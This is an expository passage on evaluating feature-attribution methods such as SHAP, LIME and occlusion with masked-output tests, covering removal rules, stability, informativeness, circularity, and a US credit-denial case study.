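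Refitting the base raises the conditional R² only to 0. The Shapley values for the conditional outputs are 1/2 for each feature, and with the best base they reach an R² of 2/3. No additive summary can do better, because the conditional outputs are the same as in the earlier example of two sentences that both date a bridge. The same model is exactly additive under the marginal rule but has an interaction under the conditional rule.

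The marginal verdict is about the model's calculation. The model uses x1 but not x2, and the scores of 1 and 0 describe this exactly. This answer would suit a programmer who wants to know which input to change.

The conditional verdict also depends on the data. Someone who knows x2 can work out x1 and therefore the model's output, so a score of 0 for x2 understates what x2 reveals. This matters if, for example, x2 is a patient's ethnicity and x1 is a code that matches it exactly. The model never reads ethnicity, but its output still differs by ethnicity. Covert and colleagues consider conditional removal useful for finding such hidden influences. They also acknowledge that it can make a feature the model doesn't use look important, and they suggest other rules for users who care about the model's mechanism. For that purpose they cite *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019),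 which treats the choice of rule as a causal problem and criticises the way SHAP averages over unused features.

### The same reversal on handwritten digits

Covert and colleagues found a similar reversal with a trained network. They used Shapley values, computed under several removal rules, to explain a 14-layer network's error on 100 MNIST digits. They then ran the deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first, and varied the removal rule there too. One of the rules used a surrogate, a second network trained to match the original's outputs from masked images.

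The table shows the network's average error as pixels are masked. A higher number means that the explanation was better at identifying important pixels. Only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Rule behind the Shapley values | Test fills pixels with zeros | Test uses the surrogate | Test uses a classifier trained on masked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.29 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Marginal | 6.80 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
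| Surrogate | 4.44 | 3.15 | 3.73 |

The order in the first column is the reverse of that in the other two. Explanations do better on a test that uses the same removal rule, much as methods do better on a test that uses the same weights on masks. The surrogate's explanations also do best in the last column, probably because the classifier there, though separate from the surrogate, also approximates conditional removal.

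A masking rule that can reverse the ranking of methods in deletion tests can also change how well their summed scores predict the model's output, though deletion results don't show how R² would change.

Filling with zeros can't measure the importance of background pixels in MNIST images. Those pixels are already zero, so "removing" one changes nothing and its score is always 0. Yet the empty space at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9. A masked-output test that also fills with zeros can't detect this omission, because masking background pixels doesn't change its outputs either.

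### Do masked inputs make sense to the model?

A more general objection is that masked inputs are unlike anything the model saw in training. Its outputs on them may therefore be arbitrary, and a test that relies on those outputs may measure how the model behaves on meaningless inputs.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a medical imaging example in which masking unimportant regions of a scan shifts the classifier's predictions towards "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. The paper calls this missingness bias and argues that it makes LIME and SHAP scores unreliable.

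An attribution can have a high R² despite the problem. Suppose that masking any patch lowers the tumour score by the same amount. An attribution could then give every patch equal credit and predict all the masked outputs perfectly. Its scores would correctly describe how the classifier reacts to masking, but they would not show a doctor where the classifier detects the tumour.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built an image classifier with hand-set weights to measure how much unfamiliar inputs can distort a test. The classifier counts pixels of certain colours and reports the most common colour, so the pixels that matter are known exactly. One version ignores unfamiliar colours. In the other, an unfamiliar colour activates extra channels with random connections to the counting part, which makes the output erratic, as a trained network's might be.

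They then ranked attribution methods by how well the scores matched the pixels that really mattered, and again by the results of three common tests. The table shows the rank correlation between the two.

| Test | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Erratic on unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N, the correlation measure from Ancona and colleagues, is the closest of the three to the masked-output test. It agreed best with the truth in both versions, but it too became less reliable when the classifier did not behave as intended, and the insertion test became almost useless.

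The choice of fixed value also mattered. The images had a very dark grey background, with each colour channel at 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. Occlusion met Zhang and colleagues' standard for faithfulness when it replaced pixels with this grey, but failed when it replaced them with black. A person could barely see the difference, but the classifier had never been given black pixels before.

Zhang and colleagues designed the erratic behaviour, so their experiment shows that it can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The risk also varies with the type of input. Deleting whole sentences from an article, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do, leaves ordinary sentences that a language model can process, whereas replacing half the words of a review with placeholders, or half an image with grey squares, produces a much more unusual input.

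*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, reviews earlier evidence that fixed replacement values can confound such tests, and notes that this led researchers to develop replacements that look more like real data. Another early approach was to remove the highest-scoring features from the whole dataset and retrain the model, so that masked inputs resembled its training data. Several attribution methods then did little better than random rankings. But the retrained model may rely on different features from the original model, which is the one that needed explaining.

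### Conditional removal and the laws of probability

Conditional removal addresses the objection by replacing masked features with values that fit the rest of the input. If it does this accurately, every input the model receives is realistic.

Covert and colleagues give a further argument for it. A classifier's output f is usually an estimate of the probability of a class given all the features. It is natural to read v(S) in the same way, as the probability of the class given only the features in S. The laws of probability then leave one option:

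v(S) = sum over possible hidden values h of [probability of h given the kept values × f(kept values, h)]

Covert and colleagues prove that conditional removal is the only rule that agrees with both the model and the distribution of the data, a property they call consistency. A similar result holds for models that estimate an average instead of a probability.

Suppose a medical record lists the same test result twice, and half of all patients test positive. A model uses only the first entry and outputs a disease probability of 0.9 for a positive result and 0.1 for a negative one. If we hide the first entry for a patient who tested positive, the marginal rule gives (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. But every patient with a positive second entry also has a positive first entry, so the model's average output for those patients is 0.9. The marginal rule's 0.5 would be right only if the two entries were unrelated.

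Other rules are consistent with an imaginary dataset. Filling with zeros, for example, is consistent with a dataset in which every feature is always zero. Covert and colleagues therefore treat the simpler rules as approximations. The marginal rule assumes that features are independent, and using a fixed average value assumes this and also that the model is linear.

The proof assumes that v(S) represents a probability given partial information. A programmer may instead want to know what the code does when one input changes and the others stay the same. The consistency result doesn't show that the marginal rule answers this question incorrectly.

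Conditional removal is also difficult in practice. A tester needs the distribution of the hidden features for each of the 2^d possible sets of kept features. Searching the data for matching rows works for a few yes/no features, but with many features or continuous values there may be no matching row.

### Learning to handle masks

One way around this is to train a surrogate. The tester shows a second network randomly masked inputs and trains it to reproduce the original model's output on the full inputs, by minimising

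average over inputs and masks of (surrogate's output on the masked input − f(full input))²

When a network receives only the visible features, the prediction that minimizes its expected squared error is the average of f over all inputs that share those features. This average is the conditional v(S), so a single network can approximate the whole table of v(S) values. The masks must be independent of the input, as they are for EVAL-X but not for L2X.

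Covert and colleagues checked this approach on a census dataset with 12 features, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Twelve features have only 4,096 subsets, so the researchers could train a separate model for every subset and use the resulting explanations as a reference. Explanations from the surrogate were the closest to the reference on average, while those from fixed values were far from it. The surrogate also produced more outliers, some with large errors.

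A surrogate adds a source of error because R² then compares the scores with the surrogate's outputs. A low value may be due to the surrogate, and a high value shows only that the scores describe the surrogate, which may differ from the original model.

Training the model itself on masked inputs avoids this gap. The model learns to treat the mask token as a sign of missing information, so the tester can run the real model on masked inputs. Covert and colleagues prove that an ideal model trained this way also gives the conditional v(S).

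Such training changes what the model does, however. In the copied-feature example, a model trained with x1 sometimes missing will learn to read x2 instead. Its real output with only x2 visible becomes 1, the same as the conditional output. The scores of 1 and 0 then get an R² of −1/3, and the low value now reflects the model's own calculation. Training with masks makes the outputs meaningful without making them additive. It can even add interactions, because it rewards a model for using one feature as a backup for another.

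### Stability under each rule

In 2023, researchers also compared the rules by how stable the resulting scores are. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved limits on how much the scores can change after a small change to the input or the model. For a change to the input, the limit for Shapley values, Banzhaf values and occlusion is

change in scores ≤ g × 2√d × change in input

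where both changes are ordinary straight-line distances. The removal rule determines g:

- For fixed values and marginal removal, g = L, the fastest rate at which the model's output can change with its input.
- For conditional removal, g = L + 2BM. B is the largest absolute output, and M measures how quickly the distribution of the hidden features can shift when the kept ones change.

M is 0 for independent features. For two standard normal features, Lin and colleagues' formula gives an M of about 1.5 if their correlation is 0.9 and about 5 if it is 0.99. Conditional removal has the weakest guarantee when features are almost perfectly correlated, which is also when its verdict differs most from that of marginal removal. The guarantee is an upper limit, and the actual change may be much smaller.

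When the model changes, the advantage reverses, and conditional removal gives more stable attributions. For example, a model that outputs x1 and one that outputs 2·x1 − x2 agree on all real data because x2 always equals x1. Marginal removal breaks the link between the features, so its Shapley values change from 1 and 0 for the first model to 2 and −1 for the second. The conditional values stay at 1/2 each. Lin and colleagues proved that the limit on how much attributions can change under conditional removal depends only on how much two models differ on realistic inputs. For marginal removal and replacement with fixed values, the limit depends on how much the models differ on any input, realistic or not.

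This makes deliberate deception possible. Lin and colleagues report that earlier researchers modified models to hide their use of sensitive features from LIME and SHAP. A lender could build a model that relies on sex for real applications but switches to income when an input looks artificial. If nearly all masked inputs look artificial, an attribution that gives weight only to income could get a high R² in a masked-output test. Conditional removal can reveal the model's reliance on sex because it produces inputs that look real.

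### Agreement and validity

A good R² under an unsuitable removal rule and a bad R² under a suitable one are different failures. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, separate them in a definition of faithfulness with two conditions. It applies to a chosen set of interventions, such as replacing words with mask tokens:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of every intervention in the set to within a tolerance ξ. In symbols, |actual change in output − predicted change| ≤ ξ.
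- Validity: the model has met such interventions in training.

Agreement is stricter than R² in one respect, because a single badly predicted mask violates it, while R² averages over masks. Like infidelity, agreement does not depend on the base.

With the copied feature and a model trained without masks, scores of 1 for x1 and 0 for x2 satisfy agreement under marginal removal with a tolerance of ξ = 0. But validity fails, because marginal removal creates inputs in which x1 and x2 differ, and the training data had none. If the model is trained on masked inputs and uses x2 as a backup, validity holds, but the same scores predict that removing x1 will lower the output by 1, and the output doesn't change. Agreement then requires ξ to be at least 1. Even the best scores for this model, 1/3 each, need ξ = 1/3.

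Madsen and colleagues argue that occlusion and SHAP usually fail on validity when applied to ordinary language models. Most such models learn to predict the next word from complete text, so they never learn what a missing word means. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 1.35 trillion tokens of text. The model learns to restore random tokens that have been replaced with a mask token. The fraction of masked tokens varies from almost none to almost all, so its training covers both lightly and heavily masked text.

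The model also has a layer that represents its internal state as a sum of contributions from more than 33,000 concepts with human-readable names, many unnamed ones, and a remainder. The score of each possible next token is an exact sum of these contributions. Removing a concept's contribution from this sum changes the output by exactly the amount that the concept's score predicts, so agreement holds with ξ = 0. This guarantee applies to the concepts in the last step of the calculation, not to the words of the prompt.

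Madsen and colleagues define a word's ideal score as the change in output when a mask token replaces the word, which is occlusion. However, they compute the scores with integrated gradients, along a path from the mask token's internal representation to the word's. The model was trained only on the two ends of this path, a mask token or a real word, so it is doubtful that the points in between are valid, although they describe the path as passing through states that the model was trained on.

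A model that has learned to restore missing words may also guess a hidden word from its neighbours. This causes the same problem as a copied feature, because the context can still supply the hidden word. In "Her acting never fails to impress", "fails" is easy to guess, so masking it may hardly change the output, even if the model relies on the word when it is there.

The results support the claim that such a model can be competitive. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues also tracked four measures of interpretability as they trained larger models:

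- how accurately the model detects the named concepts in a text
- how little the named and unnamed concepts overlap
- how much of each prediction passes through the concepts instead of the remainder
- how well the words that a concept promotes match its name

All four improved with scale, but none of them measures whether the scores for the words in a prompt add up to the right outputs when some of the words are masked. A masked-output test could measure this agreement directly. If mask tokens replaced the removed words, the model would be tested on a kind of input it has seen throughout its training.

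## What does a good score allow a reader to conclude?

Suppose an attribution reaches an R² of 0.9 on new masks. A reader can conclude that, for this input, removal rule and mask distribution, the added-up scores predict the model's output with a known typical error:

typical error = √(1 − R²) × standard deviation of the output over the masks

If masking makes a predicted disease probability vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, an R² of 0.9 means a root-mean-square error of about 0.06. At most a quarter of the masks can have an error more than twice that size.

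The score is an average over masks, so a good score doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction for any particular mask. For example, suppose a model with ten features outputs 1 for each feature present, plus another 5 if all ten are present. If each feature is kept or masked with equal probability, the best additive summary has an R² of 0.99, but it predicts about 10 for the full input, where the real output is 15. The full input is only one of 1,024 equally likely masks, so a large error there hardly affects R². A reader who cares about a particular mask should run the model on it.

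*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) treats its image results as showing faithfulness under one way of perturbing images, with no guarantee for other perturbations. Other papers conclude more from removal tests than the tests can support. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, then measures it with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Shapley in Context* (2026), on financial text, finds that removing the highest-scoring risk factors changes the output much more than removing the lowest-scoring ones, and says that this validates the attributions.

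### Other inputs

A high average R² over many film reviews shows that a method's attributions usually predict the model's output well on masked versions of such reviews. It doesn't justify applying one review's attribution scores to another review, where the same word may have the opposite effect.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, later retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, studied how much one explanation reveals about the rest of a model. They start with what the reader already knows: the model belongs to some class, such as decision trees of any depth, and gives a certain output on the input x. Many functions in the class fit that description. The explanation then rules out every function that would have received a different explanation at x. It is informative if the remaining functions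 are less complex as a group, where

complexity = average over random inputs x₁, …, xₙ and random signs σᵢ of [maximum over f of (1/n) × sum of σᵢ f(xᵢ)]

The Rademacher complexity of a group of functions measures how well the group can fit random labels. To measure this, we draw n inputs from the data, label each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and find the function in the group that best matches the labels. If the functions consistent with the explanation can match random labels as well as the whole group could, the reader has learned nothing useful about the model's outputs on other inputs.

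An explanation that repeats the model's output is perfectly accurate but rules out nothing. But if the reader knows the model is linear, its output and gradient at one input determine it completely. An explanation can also rule out some functions and still be uninformative. A shallow decision tree has zero gradient at almost every input, so learning that the gradient is zero at x excludes only the trees with a boundary exactly at x.

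The main negative result for SHAP is that knowing the SHAP values doesn't reduce the complexity at all for decision trees of unlimited depth, with marginal removal and continuous features. SHAP values at x depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x. A random input almost never shares one. A deep enough tree can therefore fit any labels on the n random inputs, with leaves small enough to avoid every input that affects the SHAP values, and still have the required average output.

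Günther and colleagues prove the same for sums of deep trees that each use one feature. This case is especially relevant to the masked-output test because such a model is exactly additive under marginal removal, so its SHAP scores predict every masked output perfectly and R² is 1. The explanation is still uninformative. An applicant's income score is the contribution of that exact income minus the average contribution of income in the data, and an income $100 higher could have any contribution.

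The two results are compatible because they concern different inputs. A masked input keeps some of the applicant's values, while the random inputs in the theorem almost surely contain none of them. The theorem is consistent with accurate predictions about masked inputs, but it rules out extending those predictions to other applicants without further assumptions.

Several assumptions make explanations informative again:

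- If the trees have a limited depth, SHAP is informative, provided that n is large enough.
- If the model is constant within each cell of a known grid and every cell can contain data, SHAP is informative for large n. With two cells per feature, this resembles features that are simply on or off.
- If the model's gradient is bounded and can't change quickly, gradient explanations are informative.
- If the gradient is bounded but may change quickly, a gradient explanation is still informative when it comes with a guarantee of local stability, meaning a limit on how fast the explanation changes within some distance of x.

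An explanation can count as "informative" even if it reveals very little about the model. The proof that SHAP values are informative for shallow trees uses only their sum, which reveals the model's average output. This is enough for the proof because a tree with few leaves can't always fit the random labels and also have that average. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't measure how much information an explanation carries.

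They also answer the objection that an explanation only has to account for one decision. They argue that explanation algorithms compute their results by running the model on other inputs, and that judging an algorithm requires comparing its explanations across inputs. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) analysed such a comparison, in which auditors or groups of users pool many decisions and explanations to check whether they are consistent, and proved upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes.

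Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing and high-risk uses under the European Union's AI Act unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. This is reasonable if the auditor knows nothing else about the model. A trained model may be far more regular than the most irregular function in its class, but a good R² at one input doesn't show this, so the auditor would need separate evidence.

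### The model's internal computation

The test uses only the model's outputs on masked inputs. One program could add 3, 2 and 1 for whichever of three features are unmasked, and another could look up the same eight totals in a stored list. Every attribution would get the same R² for both programs, so R² can't show which calculation took place. A claim about a model's reasoning process requires evidence from inside the model.

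Even the ranking of features depends on which output the scores explain. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to a language model's answers to 120 questions. For each token (a word or word piece) the model generated, Nguyen separately explained its logit, log-probability and probability. The five highest-scoring prompt tokens for any two of these outputs overlapped by only 43% to 60%, although all three measure the model's support for the same generated token.

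What a reader can conclude also depends on which features were eligible to receive a score. When the model's own earlier words were eligible, they received 29% of the total attribution, compared with 25% for the question. It would be a mistake to conclude that the question hardly mattered, because the earlier words were themselves a response to the question and the scores explain only the next step of the answer. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. When only the prompt was eligible, almost half of the prompt's five highest-scoring tokens changed.

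### Changing a feature's value

A good score on a masked-output test supports predictions only about the replacements that the removal rule makes. If the rule replaces an applicant's income with $80,000, a good R² supports a prediction for an income of $80,000 but not for $55,000. The score may not even show whether a small rise in income would help the applicant, as the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies.

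The prediction also assumes that the other features stay fixed or vary as the removal rule specifies. But closing a credit card may change an applicant's number of accounts, total credit limit and share of that limit in use at once. The lender should enter all the new values and run the model again to predict the result.

### The highest-scoring features

Readers often skip the arithmetic and look only at the top few features. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common tests can disagree about which features belong there. They describe a faithfulness test by three choices:

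- the comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model
- the assessment, meaning what counts in the explanation's favour on each of them
- the aggregation, meaning how the tester combines the assessments into one number

The masked-output test measures the squared error of the explanation's predictions on randomly masked inputs and averages the results. R² only rescales that average, in the same way for every explanation. Comprehensiveness uses a single masked input, with the chosen features removed, and gives a better score when the model's output falls further.

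Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each prefer a different explanation of the same output. Their example has four features, here called A to D:

| Features kept | Output |
|---|---|
| all four | 20 |
| all but A | 8 |
| all but B | 17 |
| all but C | 18 |
| all but D | 19 |
| A and B | 1 |
| B and C | 7 |
| C and D | 6 |
| A and D | 5 |

We compare three attributions. We compute infidelity by hiding one feature at a time, and for the other two measures we use the two highest-scoring features as the rationale.

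| Scores for A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 0 | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 1 = 19 |

The first attribution scores better than the second on infidelity but worse on sufficiency, and the third scores better than both on comprehensiveness. The first attribution consists of the occlusion scores, so it must get a perfect score when the test hides one feature at a time. This doesn't extend to larger masks. For example, it predicts that hiding C and D will lower the output by 3, but the output falls by 19.

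All three measures are exact here, so better measurement wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A list of two features could mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and a tester has to choose which meaning to check. In their view, that choice should depend on how the explanation is used and any rules that govern its use.

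### Credit denials in the United States

The case study is the notice that a US lender must send after denying credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the notice to give the principal reasons for the denial, and the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or use any particular method to choose the reasons. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on applying these requirements to complex algorithms, but the requirements remain in force.

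Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values, and the bank later filed a patent application. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Take the difference in the log-odds of default between the applicant and an approved reference profile, and divide it among the factors by Shapley value. Hiding a factor here means replacing it with the reference profile's values.
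3. Report the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which this notice leaves out something important. A short credit history and high credit utilization (the share of available credit in use) together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

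| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. If the utilization figure is a reporting error, nothing prompts the applicant to check it, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either listed factor.

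The scores are as good as additive scores can be, and the problem comes from using them to pick two reasons. The only interaction is between two factors, so the Shapley and Banzhaf values coincide, and with the best base they reach an R² of 0.85 over all 16 masks.

Choosing the factors by occlusion doesn't solve this problem. The notice would then list credit history and utilization, and correcting both would lower the log-odds by only 4, because the second correction adds nothing. Correcting the two factors on the Shapley notice would lower them by 5.5. The best pair is delinquency with either credit history or utilization, which lowers them by 7, but neither ranking puts such a pair at the top. Shanklin and colleagues also note that occlusion has its usual problem with duplicates when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty.

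A denial notice should explain why the lender didn't approve the application, so the reference profile should be close to the standard for approval. One of the regulators' example methods compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature. With that profile, the procedure could rank a factor as an applicant's worst because it is far from the 75th percentile, even if it is already good enough for approval.

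When features interact, dividing their joint effect among them avoids counting it twice, which suits a lender who wants to allocate responsibility for the score. An applicant looking for errors needs to know which corrections would make the most difference. The legal phrase "principal reasons" leaves open which of these purposes should determine the order of the reasons.

### Is the test circular?

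LIME, SHAP and occlusion all compute their scores from the model's outputs on masked inputs, and the test evaluates those scores against the same kind of output. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that a removal test is itself an attribution method. Deleting one word and recording the fall in probability, for example, gives that word's occlusion score. On this view, the test only measures how similar two attribution methods are.

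They backed this up with an experiment on a sentiment classifier. Leave-one-out deletes each word, Marg replaces it with words that a language model considers likely, and HEDGE pads the rest of the sentence. They then varied how the test altered the text. Higher is better in each column:

| Method | Test deletes high-scoring words | Test replaces them with likely words | Test pads low-scoring words |
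|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use such tests to compare methods. According to *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024), the M⁴ researchers acknowledged that LIME resembles their benchmark's tests, which may skew the results. In *FairFRESH*, Sathvik, Bora and Tejaswini (2026) explain a food recommender by scoring its components. Their Shapley scores correlated at 0.76 with the loss from removing each component, against 0.60 for Banzhaf scores. They caution that the scores and the test both rely on removing components in the same way, so the result shows that the scores agree with how the system behaves when components are removed, not that they are causally faithful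 in any stronger sense.

Zhou and Shah (2022) argue in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that if a measure really captures the quality of an explanation, researchers should search directly for the explanation that maximises it. They did this on short film reviews for comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over lists of every length. Their search scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.469 for occlusion. They found no strong evidence that the search achieved this by exploiting quirks of the model, and its explanations also did well on average on other measures.

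Regression on the test's own mask distribution gives the best additive scores for the masked-output test, so there is no need to search for them. For coin-toss masks, those scores are the exact Banzhaf values. When they beat SHAP on such masks, the ranking is mathematically certain, so a reader learns nothing new about either method from it.

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that the test uses new masks. A test of completeness can be circular, since, as Sarpong and Commey point out, a method that satisfies completeness by definition will trivially pass it. Passing would then be little evidence of how the method performs on other tests. In Nguyen's experiment, the size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with performance on the deletion test (−0.26) and the insertion test (−0.22).

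A prediction for a new mask can be wrong. For example, the exclusive-or model outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is present, and 0 otherwise. A base of 0 and scores of 1 and 1 match its outputs for the empty input and for each feature alone, but they predict 2 instead of 0 when both are present. More fitting wouldn't help, because this model's additive ceiling is 0. Real models can fail the test in the same way. In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, even the best additive scores did badly on DROP. Fitting to masked outputs guaranteed first place among additive methods, but it didn't guarantee a high R². A reader can therefore learn from R² how additive the model is, even where the fitting guarantees the ranking of methods.

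Testing on new masks doesn't address the rest of the objection. The new masks normally come from the same removal rule and distribution as the old ones, so any bias from masking affects both. A tester can reduce this problem by computing the scores with one removal rule and testing them with another, but a poor result could then mean either bad scores or a difference between the rules.

A good score on new masks also does not show that the reader needs to predict masked outputs. Zhou and Shah recommend measuring whether explanations help people with a real task. For example, a lender that sends credit notices could collect applications in which someone later corrected an error, rerun the model on the corrected versions, and count how often the original notice had named the factor whose correction changed the result.
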